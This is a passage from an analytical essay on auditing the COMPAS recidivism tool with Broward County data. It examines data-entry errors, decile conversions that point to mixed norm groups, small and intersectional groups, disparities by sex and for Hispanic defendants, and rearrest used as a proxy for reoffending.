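**recorded FPR = a + (1 − a − b) × error-free FPR.**

The false negative rate follows the same formula with b in place of the first a. For either rate, the gap between two groups is therefore the error-free gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). The table shows the result if a and b are both 5 percent, using the file without the late screenings.

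| Rate | Black, recorded | Black, error-free | White, recorded | White, error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.3% | 23.5% | 20.5% |
| False negative rate | 27.9% | 25.4% | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 54.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% | 52.0% |

In this example, the gap in false positive rates would be 23.8 percentage points without the errors instead of 21.4, so random errors make the disparity that ProPublica reported look smaller. They also weaken prediction, since without them COMPAS would flag recidivists 34 points more often than non-recidivists, compared with 30 in the recorded data.

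The errors widen the gap in predictive value between black and white defendants, which is 6.0 points in the recorded data but would be 3.7 without them. As scores become more random, each group's predictive value moves closer to its base rate, and the base rates are about 13 points apart. Random errors in the scores therefore make COMPAS look less fair by Northpointe's standard, which compares predictive values, while making it look fairer by ProPublica's, which compares error rates.

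Errors concentrated in one group can create a gap in false positive rates. Suppose that COMPAS, with correct entries, would have had the same rate for Black and white defendants, but clerks overlooked the earlier offences of many white defendants. To produce the recorded gap, these omissions would have had to cause wrongly low scores for 318 of the 1,139 white non-recidivists who scored low, or 28 percent. Nothing in the 17 cases suggests errors on that scale. The table does not list race, and it covers the violence score, whereas ProPublica's main comparison used the general score.

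Errors concentrated in one group can also hide part of a gap. Clerks can make more mistakes when entering a long record, and an overlooked arrest can only lower the score. Rudin and colleagues note that black defendants tend to have longer criminal histories, so omissions may lower their scores more often. If a tenth of the black non-recidivists who should have been flagged got low scores for this reason, and no white defendants did, the gap without these errors would be 26 points.

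The public data cannot show which of these situations is real. For each group, an audit has two recorded error rates but four unknowns (the two error-free rates and the shares a and b), so many combinations of values fit the same table. Comparing scores with criminal histories does not resolve this, because the files contain the scores but not the entries that produced them. A low score beside a long record could mean that a clerk omitted the arrests, that ProPublica attached the wrong person's history, or that the formula gives old offences little weight.

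The Broward Sheriff's Office could use the completed forms to distinguish between these explanations. It could draw a random sample of forms for each racial group, check the entries against the original records and run the corrected forms through the software. If agencies have the access that Jackson and Mendoza describe, the office could do this without Northpointe revealing the weights.

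## Raw scores that do not match their published deciles

Wrong entries on the form can make a raw score wrong, but converting the raw score into a decile should be mechanical. Each decile's cut-point is the highest raw score in that tenth of the norm group, and the software only has to check which cut-points a defendant's raw score exceeds. Two people with different raw scores can share a decile, but if the software uses the same norm group for both, the person with the higher raw score cannot get the lower decile.

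Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* that Broward's records break this rule. One man has a raw score of 0.14 for general recidivism and a decile of 7, while another has a lower raw score, 0.11, but a higher decile, 8.

### How the reversals came to light

Van Woerkom and colleagues, who study legal reasoning, were testing a model of precedent. If a court has rated one defendant a 5, the model requires at least a 5 for anyone who is at least as risky in every respect. Their program applies this rule by comparing each record in a dataset with every other. Records with equal or higher inputs set a ceiling on that record's output, and records with equal or lower inputs set a floor. If the floor is above the ceiling, the record is inconsistent.

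They applied the test to the supervision level from 1 to 4 that COMPAS recommends, which depends mainly on the risk scores. 84 percent of the records were consistent when the inputs were raw scores, and 100 percent were when the inputs were deciles. This increase should be impossible, because grouping scores into deciles turns some unequal scores into ties. More records can then be compared, which can add contradictions but not remove any. The deciles therefore had to be in a different order from the raw scores.

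The two men show what had happened:

| | Failure to appear, raw (decile) | General recidivism, raw (decile) | Violence, raw (decile) | Supervision level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One man | 21 (3) | 0.14 (7) | −0.95 (9) | 3 |
| The other | 19 (3) | 0.11 (8) | −1.21 (8) | 4 |

The second man has the lower raw score on all three scales, but COMPAS recommended the closest supervision for him.

### What the percentages mean

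Van Woerkom and colleagues converted the raw scores to deciles using the cut-points in the 2019 edition of the practitioner's guide, and counted how often the result matched the recorded decile. They also ran the consistency test on each scale, with the raw score as the only input and the decile as the output.

| | Failure to appear | General recidivism | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciles that match the published cut-points | 2% | 6% | 28% |
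| Records with a consistent decile | 47% | 23% | 100% |

One wrong decile can make many correct records count as inconsistent, so a consistency of 23 percent does not mean that 77 percent of the deciles are wrong. Suppose 100 people have correct deciles, ten in each, and someone adds one person with the highest raw score and a decile of 1. That record conflicts with all 90 people in deciles 2 to 10, so the test counts 91 of the 101 records as inconsistent, although only one decile is wrong.

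The 2 percent match rate for failure-to-appear scores may mean only that the 2012 *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* describes a different scale. On the guide's pretrial release scale, the top decile starts just above 4.38. Broward's failure-to-appear scores run up to 50, and their lowest decile ends at 16. If van Woerkom and colleagues used cut-points like the guide's, they put nearly everyone in decile 10.

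The 28 percent for violence is harder to understand. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), a doctoral thesis that continues the work, van Woerkom reconstructed the cut-points behind Broward's violence deciles. All nine are within 0.06 of those in the 2012 guide, and most deciles are at least 0.24 wide, so about nine in ten scores should match. The 6 percent for general recidivism also looks too low, because one of the sets of cut-points in the thesis is close to the guide's and covers more than a third of the assessments.

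Mixing up the two scales could explain both figures. The 2024 paper's list of violence cut-points is almost identical to one the thesis gives for general recidivism. If the comparison also swapped the scales, it would have put most general scores in the top deciles and most violence scores in the lowest decile, so few of either would have matched. This would not affect the consistency results, which do not depend on published cut-points.

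### Swapped entries, conversion errors or several norm groups

In 2024, van Woerkom and colleagues could only list possible causes: a conversion error, scales that changed over the years, different norm groups for different people, or scores swapped between people.

The violence scale has no reversals in about 12,500 assessments, which is good evidence against random mistakes. If only the deciles had been mixed up, reversals should have appeared there too, and a conversion that failed at random would probably also have produced some. Exchanging two people's complete results would not produce reversals on any scale, because each raw score would have moved with its decile.

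The thesis attributes the reversals to several norm groups. To estimate how many, van Woerkom linked every two assessments that contradicted each other, then used an algorithm to sort the assessments into a small number of sets with no linked pair in the same set. Ten sets would be enough for any file, because people with the same decile cannot contradict each other. Broward's general recidivism scores needed three, as did the failure-to-appear scores, and the violence scores needed one. Here are the middle cut-points for general recidivism, with letters added for the three sets:

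| | Assessments | Decile 3 ends at | Decile 4 | Decile 5 | Decile 6 | Decile 7 | Decile 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5,230 | −1.03 | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.37 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| Set B | 4,440 | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Set C | 2,840 | −0.92 | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 2012 guide, composite group | | −0.70 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

These sets account for the two men's deciles. A raw score of 0.14 falls in decile 7 only in set B, and 0.11 falls in decile 8 in sets A and C.

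Northpointe's documents make this explanation plausible. The 2012 guide lists eight norm groups: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite of these, each for men and for women. By default, the software compares people with the composite group for their sex. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, an agency can choose more than one norm group. In the composite group, 53 percent were on probation, 34 percent were serving short sentences and 14 percent longer ones, according to *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), a German paper on risk assessment tools.

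The sorting algorithm had no information about sex, yet more than 99.5 percent of the people in sets B and C are men. Separate norms for women would also explain two of ProPublica's results. Women were more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score in its regression, and high-scoring women were less likely to reoffend than high-scoring men. Both results would follow if women reach the same decile with lower raw scores than men, as they would under set A's cut-points.

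Sex cannot be the whole explanation, because both people in the printed pair are men, and it does not explain why one set of cut-points fits everyone's violence scores. Differences between the county's divisions are also an unlikely cause. The three sets total 12,510 assessments, about as many as expected from the 11,757 people scored before trial, since 688 of them had more than one screening date. Pretrial Services alone therefore seems to have used several conversions.

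The county may have changed its norm group during 2013 or 2014. Blomberg and colleagues found in 2010 that it did not calibrate scores separately for men and women, so if it later did, it must have switched at some point. Agencies do reconsider their norm groups. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's corrections department, compares the state's own assessments from 2012 and 2013 with Northpointe's composite group to choose a norm group for the future. If Broward made such a change, the sets should separate by screening date, but van Woerkom did not report testing this.

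Set C may not be a norm group. Its cut-points are the same as set B's, moved up by one decile, which would be surprising if the sets came from two different populations. The algorithm may have produced a third set mainly to fit people whose raw scores fall exactly on one of set B's cut-points and who got the higher of the two possible deciles. Many assessments fit more than one set, and van Woerkom notes that set B could include at least 6,698, so set C could be much smaller than the table shows.

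### When a reversal changes an audit

The reversal between the two men does not affect an audit that uses the usual threshold of 5, because both scored at or above it. It would affect an audit that uses a threshold of 8, as ProPublica did in one of its checks, or one that compares the medium and high categories.

Reversals between 4 and 5 change who is flagged. A person with a raw score of −0.5 gets a 6 with set A's cut-points and a 4 with set B's. Everyone with a raw score above −0.82 and up to −0.39 is likewise flagged with set A's cut-points but not with set B's. Since each decile holds a tenth of its norm group, this range should contain about 17 to 19 percent of people. If Broward's defendants are spread in the same way, the flag depends on the norm group for roughly 1,200 to 1,400 of the 7,214 people in the two-year file.

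The mismatches are enough to change the error rates considerably. Each black non-recidivist reclassified from flagged to low risk lowers the false positive rate for black defendants by 0.056 percentage points, so reclassifying 100 lowers it by 5.6 points. Lowering it to the recorded rate for white defendants would require reclassifying 384, nearly half of the 805 black non-recidivists who were flagged.

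The effect on the gap between black and white defendants is probably much smaller, because none of the norm groups in the guide is based on race. The mixture can affect the gap only if one racial group was scored with set A's cut-points more often than the other, for example because it includes more women or more people screened before a change of norms. Suppose 18 percent of the non-recidivists in each group have raw scores in the sensitive range. If the share scored with set A's cut-points is 20 points higher in one group, that alone will raise its false positive rate by 3.6 points relative to the other group's. The recorded gap in false positive rates is 21.4 points. A single conversion for everyone would narrow or widen it, depending on which group was scored with set A's cut-points more often.

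As with wrong entries on the form, an audit needs to remove this effect only if it is testing the COMPAS formula. It can do so by putting everyone on the same scale. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) avoids the problem by using raw scores, which it converts into probabilities of recidivism with a regression that treats each racial group separately.

Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) argue in *Code is law* that COMPAS is biased against defendants in general, and find that a judge who wanted the fewest errors should set the cutoff at a score of 9. According to van Woerkom, they calculated new deciles by ranking all the raw scores together. This puts everyone on one scale, but a 9 in their study is not equivalent to the 9 a Broward judge would have seen. Van Woerkom suggests analysing an enlarged set B by itself, which keeps the original deciles but leaves out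 nearly all women.

Other researchers still pool the deciles. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses 60,789 observations, about two thirds from pretrial services and most of the rest from probation, and splits them at decile 5. ProPublica received scores for only 18,610 people, so the paper probably counts each person's three risk scores as separate observations. Pooling would then treat a 5 for failure to appear and a 5 for violence as the same result, as well as ignoring any differences between norm groups.

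Tabulating the public data would show how much the mixture matters for each race. An analyst could take the 6,216 defendants left after Barenstein's correction, add their raw general recidivism scores from ProPublica's database, and select those with scores above −0.82 and up to −0.39. The analyst would then count, for each combination of race and recorded outcome, how many have a decile of 4 or less and how many have 5 or more. If black and white non-recidivists in this range were flagged equally often, the norm groups would explain little of the gap in false positive rates. If not, the analyst could apply set B's cut-points to all 6,216 people and recalculate the rates. Splitting the same counts by sex and month of screening would help show why the county's deciles follow more than one scale.

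## Race and sex categories with very unequal numbers

Splitting the COMPAS data by race or sex produces groups of very different sizes. ProPublica's regression sample of 6,172 defendants included 3,175 who were black, 2,103 who were white, and 343 whose race the Sheriff's Office had marked as "Other". The three remaining categories had 551 people in total.

| Group | People | Share of the sample |
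|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 51.4% |
| White | 2,103 | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | about 509 | 8.2% |
| Other | 343 | 5.6% |
| Asian | about 31 | 0.5% |
| Native American | about 11 | 0.2% |
| Men | 4,997 | 81.0% |
| Women | 1,175 | 19.0% |

The standard errors in ProPublica's regression are consistent with this split of the 551. A standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's size, so the standard error for Native American defendants should be almost seven times the one for Hispanic defendants, and it is six times as large.

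The two-year file has similar proportions. Broward scored few Asian or Native American people, so the imbalance is not itself an error. But it limits which groups an audit can measure, and each wrong name, date or label has a larger effect on the results for small groups.

### How precise each group's rates are

A false positive rate measured on a sample differs by chance from the rate COMPAS would have among a much larger number of similar defendants. If n people have no recorded new offence and the tool flagged a share r of them, the 95 percent confidence interval extends this far on either side of r:

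**1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)**

For the 1,795 black defendants in the two-year file with no recorded new offence, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from 42.5 to 47.1 percent. For the 1,488 white defendants, it runs from 21.3 to 25.6 percent. The gap between the two groups is 21.4 points, with a margin of 3.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The 11 Native American defendants are a different matter. In the regression sample, 2,809 of the 6,172 people were recorded recidivists, or 45.5 percent. At that rate, six of the 11 would have no new offence on record. The formula above fails for so few people, but the binomial distribution gives exact intervals for every possible result:

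| Flagged, out of six | False positive rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0–46% |
| 1 | 17% | 0–64% |
| 2 | 33% | 4–78% |
| 3 | 50% | 12–88% |
| 4 | 67% | 22–96% |
| 5 | 83% | 36–100% |
| 6 | 100% | 54–100% |

If COMPAS flagged three of the six defendants, the confidence interval would span about three quarters of the range from 0 to 100 percent. Any number flagged from zero to four is compatible with both the false positive rate for black defendants (44.8 percent) and the rate for white defendants (23.5 percent). An audit of this group could therefore miss a disparity as large as the one ProPublica reported.

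ProPublica's regression has the same problem. The estimated odds of a medium or high score were four times as high for Native American defendants as for comparable white defendants, and 1.6 times as high for black defendants. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 18 times for Native American defendants and from 1.4 to 1.8 times for black defendants, so only the disparity for black defendants is distinguishable from no disparity.

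### Dropping and merging the small groups

Simson and colleagues found eight different ways of handling race in papers that used COMPAS, and many researchers remove or combine the small groups. There are practical reasons for doing so. If a researcher sets aside a third of the regression sample to test a model, the test data will contain about ten Asian and four Native American defendants, too few for a meaningful rate. Many methods for making models fairer are also easiest to apply to two groups.

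Removing the small groups does not change the comparison between black and white defendants, but it leaves about 15 percent of the people out of the audit. Merging them can change the comparison considerably. ProPublica published error tables for black defendants, white defendants and everyone, so subtraction gives the rates for the 1,064 people in the remaining categories:

| Rate | Black | White | Everyone else |
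|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 58.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 55.7% |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 36.1% |

The smaller racial categories have a combined false positive rate closer to that of white defendants than to that of black defendants. Comparing black defendants with everyone else gives false positive rates of 44.8 and 22.0 percent, a gap of 22.8 points. Comparing white defendants with all "non-white" defendants gives 23.5 and 37.7 percent, a gap of 14.2 points. Merging the small groups with black defendants therefore removes a third of the disparity that ProPublica reported.

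Measures of overall performance have a similar weakness because they are averages weighted by group size. Men make up 81 percent of the two-year file, so overall accuracy is 0.81 times the accuracy for men plus 0.19 times the accuracy for women. If accuracy for women fell by ten percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by about two. If COMPAS were wrong about every Native American defendant in the regression sample, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 points.

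### What the scores mean for women

COMPAS was equally accurate for men and women at the usual cutoff of 5, with 65.4 percent of its predictions correct for each. But ProPublica found that among people with high scores, 47.5 percent of the women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. Northpointe offered a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

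*Fairness by Gender*, a teaching notebook by computer scientist Allen Downey from *Elements of Data Science*, repeats the error analysis by sex for the 7,214 people in the two-year file.

| Rate | Men (5,819) | Women (1,395) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 67.0% | 75.7% |
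| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |

COMPAS has unequal error rates and fairly similar predictive values across races, but almost equal error rates and unequal predictive values across sexes. Chouldechova's identity explains both patterns: when base rates differ between groups, as they do here for both race and sex, error rates and predictive values cannot all be equal. ProPublica's test, which compares error rates, would therefore find no bias by sex, while Northpointe's test, which compares predictive values, would find bias.

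The 12-point difference in positive predictive value has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smaller number of women does not explain it. But both values are too high, because the two-year file contains too many recidivists. If the surplus inflated the odds of recidivism by the same factor for both sexes (about 1.44), the corrected values would be roughly 55 percent for men and 42 percent for women, which means most flagged women would have no new offence on record.

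Downey also found that, at every score, women were less likely than men to have a new charge. A woman's score was one to two points higher than that of a man with the same recorded risk. Downey calculated that equalising predictive values would require a cutoff of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rate would then be 39 percent for men and 9 percent for women, and COMPAS would miss 74 percent of female recidivists compared with 31 percent of male ones. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a later version of the analysis, Downey nevertheless concludes that COMPAS is unfair to women. That conclusion depends on treating it as more important for a score to indicate the same risk for both sexes than for error rates to be equal.

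Melissa Hamilton (2019), in *The sexist algorithm*, reached the same conclusion using the regression sample of 6,172. Of the women rated high risk for violence, 25 percent reoffended violently, compared with 52 percent of the men, according to *Justice served?* (2019), Research Outreach's description of the study. Hamilton suggests that Northpointe developed the algorithm mostly on men and left out factors that matter more for women, such as trauma, past sexual victimisation and parental stress.

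Part of the difference may instead come from the norm groups, if women reach a given decile for general recidivism with lower raw scores than men. ProPublica's regressions are consistent with this. Women's odds of a medium or high score were 1.25 times those of comparable men on the general scale, but only about half those of comparable men on the violence scale, which uses the same cut-points for everyone. But Hamilton's figures for violence show that a high score on that scale still corresponded to a lower risk for women than for men, so the norm groups cannot explain the whole difference.

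In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that using COMPAS at his sentencing violated due process because the tool treated sex as a risk factor. The state's supreme court disagreed. It reasoned that a tool that does not distinguish men from women "will misclassify both genders", according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Broward's results for women support that reasoning.

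### Hamilton's audit of Hispanic defendants

Hamilton's *The Biased Algorithm* compares Hispanic defendants with everyone else in the same sample. The recorded recidivism rate was 20 percent lower among Hispanic defendants, and their average scores were lower too. But a high-risk rating predicted recidivism less well for them. Of those rated high risk, 57 percent of Hispanic defendants were recorded recidivists, compared with 75 percent of the others. Hispanic defendants rated medium risk were recorded as recidivists almost as often as those rated high risk, so the distinction between the two categories was of little use to a judge.

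Hamilton then used the regression method that Flores and colleagues had applied to black and white defendants. Each extra decile was associated with 32 percent higher odds of recidivism in the whole sample, but the increase was significantly smaller among Hispanic defendants (p = 0.015). Adjusting for age, sex and prior offences did not change this. The average scores of recidivists and non-recidivists were also closer among Hispanic defendants, at about one decile apart, compared with at least two among the others.

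Hamilton concludes from these results that COMPAS overpredicts risk for Hispanic defendants. The evidence supports this for defendants with high scores, though it comes from few people. The 20 percent difference in recidivism implies that about 190 of the 509 Hispanic defendants were recorded recidivists. COMPAS rated 14 percent of those recidivists high risk, or about 27 people. If these 27 made up 57 percent of the high-risk group, that group had about 47 members, and the margin of error on the 57 percent is about 14 points. The difference from 75 percent is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 18 points.

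The evidence that COMPAS overpredicts Hispanic defendants' risk across the whole scale is weaker. After adjusting for the decile score, Hamilton found no significant difference in general recidivism between Hispanic and other defendants (p = 0.38). In ProPublica's regression, the odds of a medium or high score were about 35 percent lower for Hispanic defendants than for comparable white defendants, the opposite of what one would expect if COMPAS generally exaggerated their risk.

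Hamilton also argues that one need not choose between ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards, because COMPAS did worse for Hispanic defendants on both the share of recidivists it flagged and the positive predictive value. However, ProPublica's main complaint was that COMPAS wrongly flagged too many black defendants who did not reoffend, and by that measure Hispanic defendants did slightly better than others. Because COMPAS flagged a smaller share of Hispanic recidivists, more of them received scores that were too low, an error that helps the defendant and harms the public.

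Hamilton found that COMPAS flagged about one and a half times as large a share of recidivists among non-Hispanic defendants as among Hispanic defendants. The choice of comparison group exaggerates this difference, because most of the non-Hispanic defendants are black, and COMPAS flagged 72 percent of black recidivists but only 52 percent of white ones. A comparison with white defendants alone would show a smaller gap.

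### How the Sheriff's Office recorded race

All these comparisons rely on the Sheriff's Office's labels, which put each defendant in one of six categories: black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that this classification treats Hispanic as a race. The US Census Bureau treats it as an ethnicity, which a person of any race can have. A black Hispanic defendant has to be recorded as either black or Hispanic, and the data do not show how staff decided. The classification also has no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders.

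Officers may also record the same person's race differently from one arrest to the next, for example as white and then as Hispanic. Bao and colleagues cite *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) for statistics showing that officers' racial labels were inconsistent for every group except people they designated as black. According to HRDAG's *Overbooking’s Impact on Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools*, the study's data came from a San Francisco trial of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, rather than from Broward. If Broward's labels follow the same pattern, the figures for black defendants are the most reliable and those for Hispanic defendants are among the least.

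The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they are related to the scores. Unrelated errors shrink the measured gap, as random errors in the scores do. For example, if 5 percent of the non-recidivists recorded as black were really white, and 5 percent of those recorded as white were really black, the true false positive rates would be 46.0 percent for black defendants and 22.3 percent for white defendants, a gap of 23.8 points instead of the measured 21.4. The San Francisco evidence suggests that errors between these two groups are rare, so the real effect is probably smaller than in this example.

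Errors related to the scores can do more than shrink a gap. Suppose COMPAS flagged 80 of 400 Hispanic non-recidivists, and staff recorded 100 of the 400 as white. If those 100 mostly had low scores and only five were flagged, the false positive rate for people recorded as Hispanic would be 75 out of 300, or 25%, instead of the correct 20%.

| | Correct labels | Recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic false positive rate | 80 / 400 = 20.0% | 75 / 300 = 25.0% |
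| White false positive rate | 344 / 1,388 = 24.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |

Hispanic defendants have the lower rate by almost five points with the correct labels, but the higher rate with the recorded labels. The same 100 errors change the Hispanic rate by 5 points but the white rate by only 1.3, because the white group is much larger.

Bao and colleagues review several statistical methods for measuring disparities when group labels are unreliable. Most require some knowledge of how often the labels are wrong. Some can show that a correction has reduced a disparity but not how large the disparity is, which limits their use in criminal justice, where the size matters. Bao and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may first have to measure how often police and jails misrecord race.

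### Testing small and overlapping groups

A tool can look acceptable for black defendants and for women but still treat black women badly. An intersectional audit looks for such cases, but the groups it examines quickly become small. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) found in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that two of the 36 combinations of ProPublica's six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes are empty. The data contain no Asian or Native American women under 25.

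Audits commonly compare each group with everyone else and report unfairness if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points. The same threshold applies to a group of ten people and a group of 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues replace it with a statistical test that accounts for group size. They apply the test to statistical parity, the difference between the share of a group that receives a favourable prediction and the share among everyone else.

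Their procedure counts the favourable and unfavourable predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it calculates a confidence interval with a formula based on the normal distribution. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method that starts by treating all possible combinations of the four proportions as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the counts, and draws many random samples from the result. The middle 95 percent of the sampled differences form the interval. In both cases, the procedure reports a disparity only if the interval excludes zero.

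The Bayesian method is necessary because the normal formula can give far too narrow an interval for a tiny group. If everyone in the group gets the same prediction, the formula's estimate of the variation within the group is zero. For a group of two people in the Adult census data, the formula put the difference between −20.4 and −19.2 percentage points. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points, a more reasonable range for so small a group.

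Ferrara and colleagues trained a standard model on the two-year COMPAS file to predict recidivism, using 20 random splits into training and test data. For one small intersectional group, the model was unfair by the ten-point threshold in about half of the splits but not in the rest, while the new test consistently found too little evidence to call it unfair. For another small group, the disparity exceeded the threshold, but the test could not distinguish it from chance. For a larger group, the threshold results again varied between splits, but the test detected a disparity every time.

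These results concern the trained model, not the COMPAS scores. Statistical parity also does not measure whether the predictions were right, so a significant difference may reflect differences in the groups' recorded risk. However, this makes it useful for flawed data, because errors in the test outcomes cannot affect the comparison. When Ferrara and colleagues compared predictions only among people with the favourable outcome, the intervals were wider because each group contained fewer such people.

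The study also calculates how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence of a disadvantage. If half of all people receive an unfavourable prediction, at least nine members of a group of ten must receive one before the test reports a disadvantage. If 90 percent of all people receive one, the group must have at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, because the chance that 35 random people would all be in that 90 percent is 0.9 to the power of 35, or 2.5 percent. COMPAS flagged 46 percent of the people in the two-year file, so by similar reasoning it would have to flag at least nine of 11 Native American defendants before an auditor could rule out chance.

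In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Ferrara (2026) calls the range below such a limit a "no-power zone". A group in that zone may face severe discrimination that the test cannot detect, so failing to find a disparity there is not evidence of fair treatment.

Another proposal, by Kearns and co-authors, multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population. This prevents tiny groups from causing false alarms, but it also means that their disparities will almost certainly not affect the audit's result. With 11 people in 6,172, even a difference of 100 percentage points for Native American defendants would count as only 0.2 points. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), by Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues, tested existing measures on 18 datasets. It argues that measures that combine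 raw estimates from many small groups can become meaningless, while those that relax the standard for small groups to make estimation possible can be morally inadequate.

Testing many groups also raises the chance of false alarms. At the usual 5 percent level, an auditor who separately tests the 34 combinations that contain anyone should expect one or two false alarms even if the tool treats them all alike. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, designed a search that allows for this. For each member of a protected group, such as black defendants, it estimates the result expected for a similar person outside the group. It then finds the subgroup whose actual results differ most from these estimates, and tests whether that difference is significant by comparing it with the largest differences the same search finds when there is no bias.

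Boxer and colleagues inserted biases into 100 partly artificial datasets built from COMPAS, and the method located them more accurately than two earlier methods. They also report finding biases in COMPAS that earlier audits had missed. Auditors who use the search don't have to guess in advance which combinations matter, but it cannot supply information about people who are not in the data. The wrong ages in ProPublica's file would also put some defendants in the wrong subgroup.

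### Rare outcomes

Groups can be large and similar in size even when the outcome under study is rare. In ProPublica's sample for violent recidivism, 1,918 people were black and 1,459 were white, enough for a comparison by race. But only 652 of the 4,020 defendants, or 16 percent, had a new violent offence on record, and that percentage is too high because the file leaves out non-violent recidivists.

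Unequal group sizes mainly make the smaller group's rates less precise. A rare outcome, by contrast, lowers the positive predictive value for every group, as removing the surplus recidivists did. If a tool flags 60 percent of recidivists and 30 percent of non-recidivists, 62 percent of the people it flags are recidivists at a base rate of 45 percent, but only 28 percent at a base rate of 16 percent. ProPublica found that 20 percent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so, compared with 61 percent for recidivism in general. Much of that difference arises because violent recidivism is rarer.

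Accuracy is also misleading, because predicting that nobody will commit a violent offence is right for 84 percent of the 4,020 people, while the tool in the example would be right for only 68 percent. Adding more people from a small racial group would not fix this, because most of them would also have no violent offence.

Reoffending rates can be erratic when a group is small and the outcome is rare, as Hamilton's results for Hispanic defendants show. Among those rated medium risk for violence, 8 percent reoffended violently, compared with 27 percent of non-Hispanic defendants in that category. The rate for Hispanic defendants fell to zero at decile 7, rose sharply at deciles 8 and 9, and dropped back to zero at decile 10. Hamilton takes this as evidence that the violence score does not work properly for this group.

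The numbers are too small to support much of that reading. If Hispanic defendants make up the same share of the smaller categories in this sample as in the general one, there are about 370 of them. Hamilton reports that their rate of violent recidivism was 41 percent lower than that of other defendants, which implies about 36 violent recidivists, or fewer than four per decile on average. If only five Hispanic defendants scored 10 and each had a 40 percent chance of a new violent offence, there would be an 8 percent chance that none had one. Combining the low and medium categories, as Hamilton suggests, would give steadier rates but would hide any real difference between them.

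## Rearrest recorded in place of reoffending

Northpointe designed the COMPAS recidivism score to predict new offences. Nobody can observe every offence, so when the company tested the score in 2009, it counted arrests that led to a charge and a court filing. ProPublica adapted this definition and required a jail booking. The outcome column therefore shows what the police and courts of one county did, which is only a proxy for what the defendants did.

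### What the outcome column misses and what it adds

An offence reaches the column only if the police learn of it and arrest the right person, the jail books that person, and the Broward clerk's office has the case. If any of these steps fails, the dataset can list a reoffender as a non-recidivist. A shoplifter who gets a notice to appear in court and never goes to jail is not counted as a recidivist. Neither is a man arrested for burglary in neighbouring Miami-Dade, because the charges come only from Broward. If he then went to a Florida prison, he might be missing from the two-year file entirely, because statewide prison records would show him in custody and the file includes non-recidivists only if they had two years at liberty.

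The column also includes people who may have done nothing wrong, since the definition requires a charge but not a conviction. Some of the arrests it includes have little to do with pretrial release. Bao and colleagues point out that a pretrial prediction applies only until the case closes. A later arrest starts a new case, for which staff should fill out a new assessment. ProPublica followed people for two years whether or not their cases had closed. Although this fairly tests a score intended to cover two years, it is a poor test of whether a judge should have released someone until trial.

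ProPublica did not report how many of the new arrests came after the original case closed. Suppose half did, and COMPAS flagged those people as often as other recidivists. In the file without the late screenings, counting only pretrial arrests would then halve the positive predictive value, from 52 to 26 percent. The overall false positive rate would rise from 32 to 39 percent, and the gap in that rate between black and white defendants would grow from 21.4 to 23.9 percentage points.

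### Defendants in custody

People in jail have little chance to commit an offence that leads to a new booking. If judges follow the scores at all, the people they hold longest are mostly those with high scores. ProPublica reported that defendants in the data spent an average of 623 of the 730 days in two years outside custody, with a standard deviation of 329 days. Late screening dates explain part of the shortfall, but the large spread means some people had far less opportunity to reoffend than others.

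In what researchers call the selective labels problem, an earlier decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. The COMPAS dataset, for example, cannot show what a detained defendant would have done if a judge had released him.

The effect on an audit depends on how the audit treats these people. Suppose 600 of 1,000 high-scoring defendants would reoffend if released, as would 300 of 1,000 low-scoring defendants. Judges hold 40 percent of the high scorers and 10 percent of the low scorers for the whole two years, choosing at random within each group.

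| Rate | Everyone released | Detained people counted as non-recidivists | Detained people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 47% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 33% | 43% | 43% |

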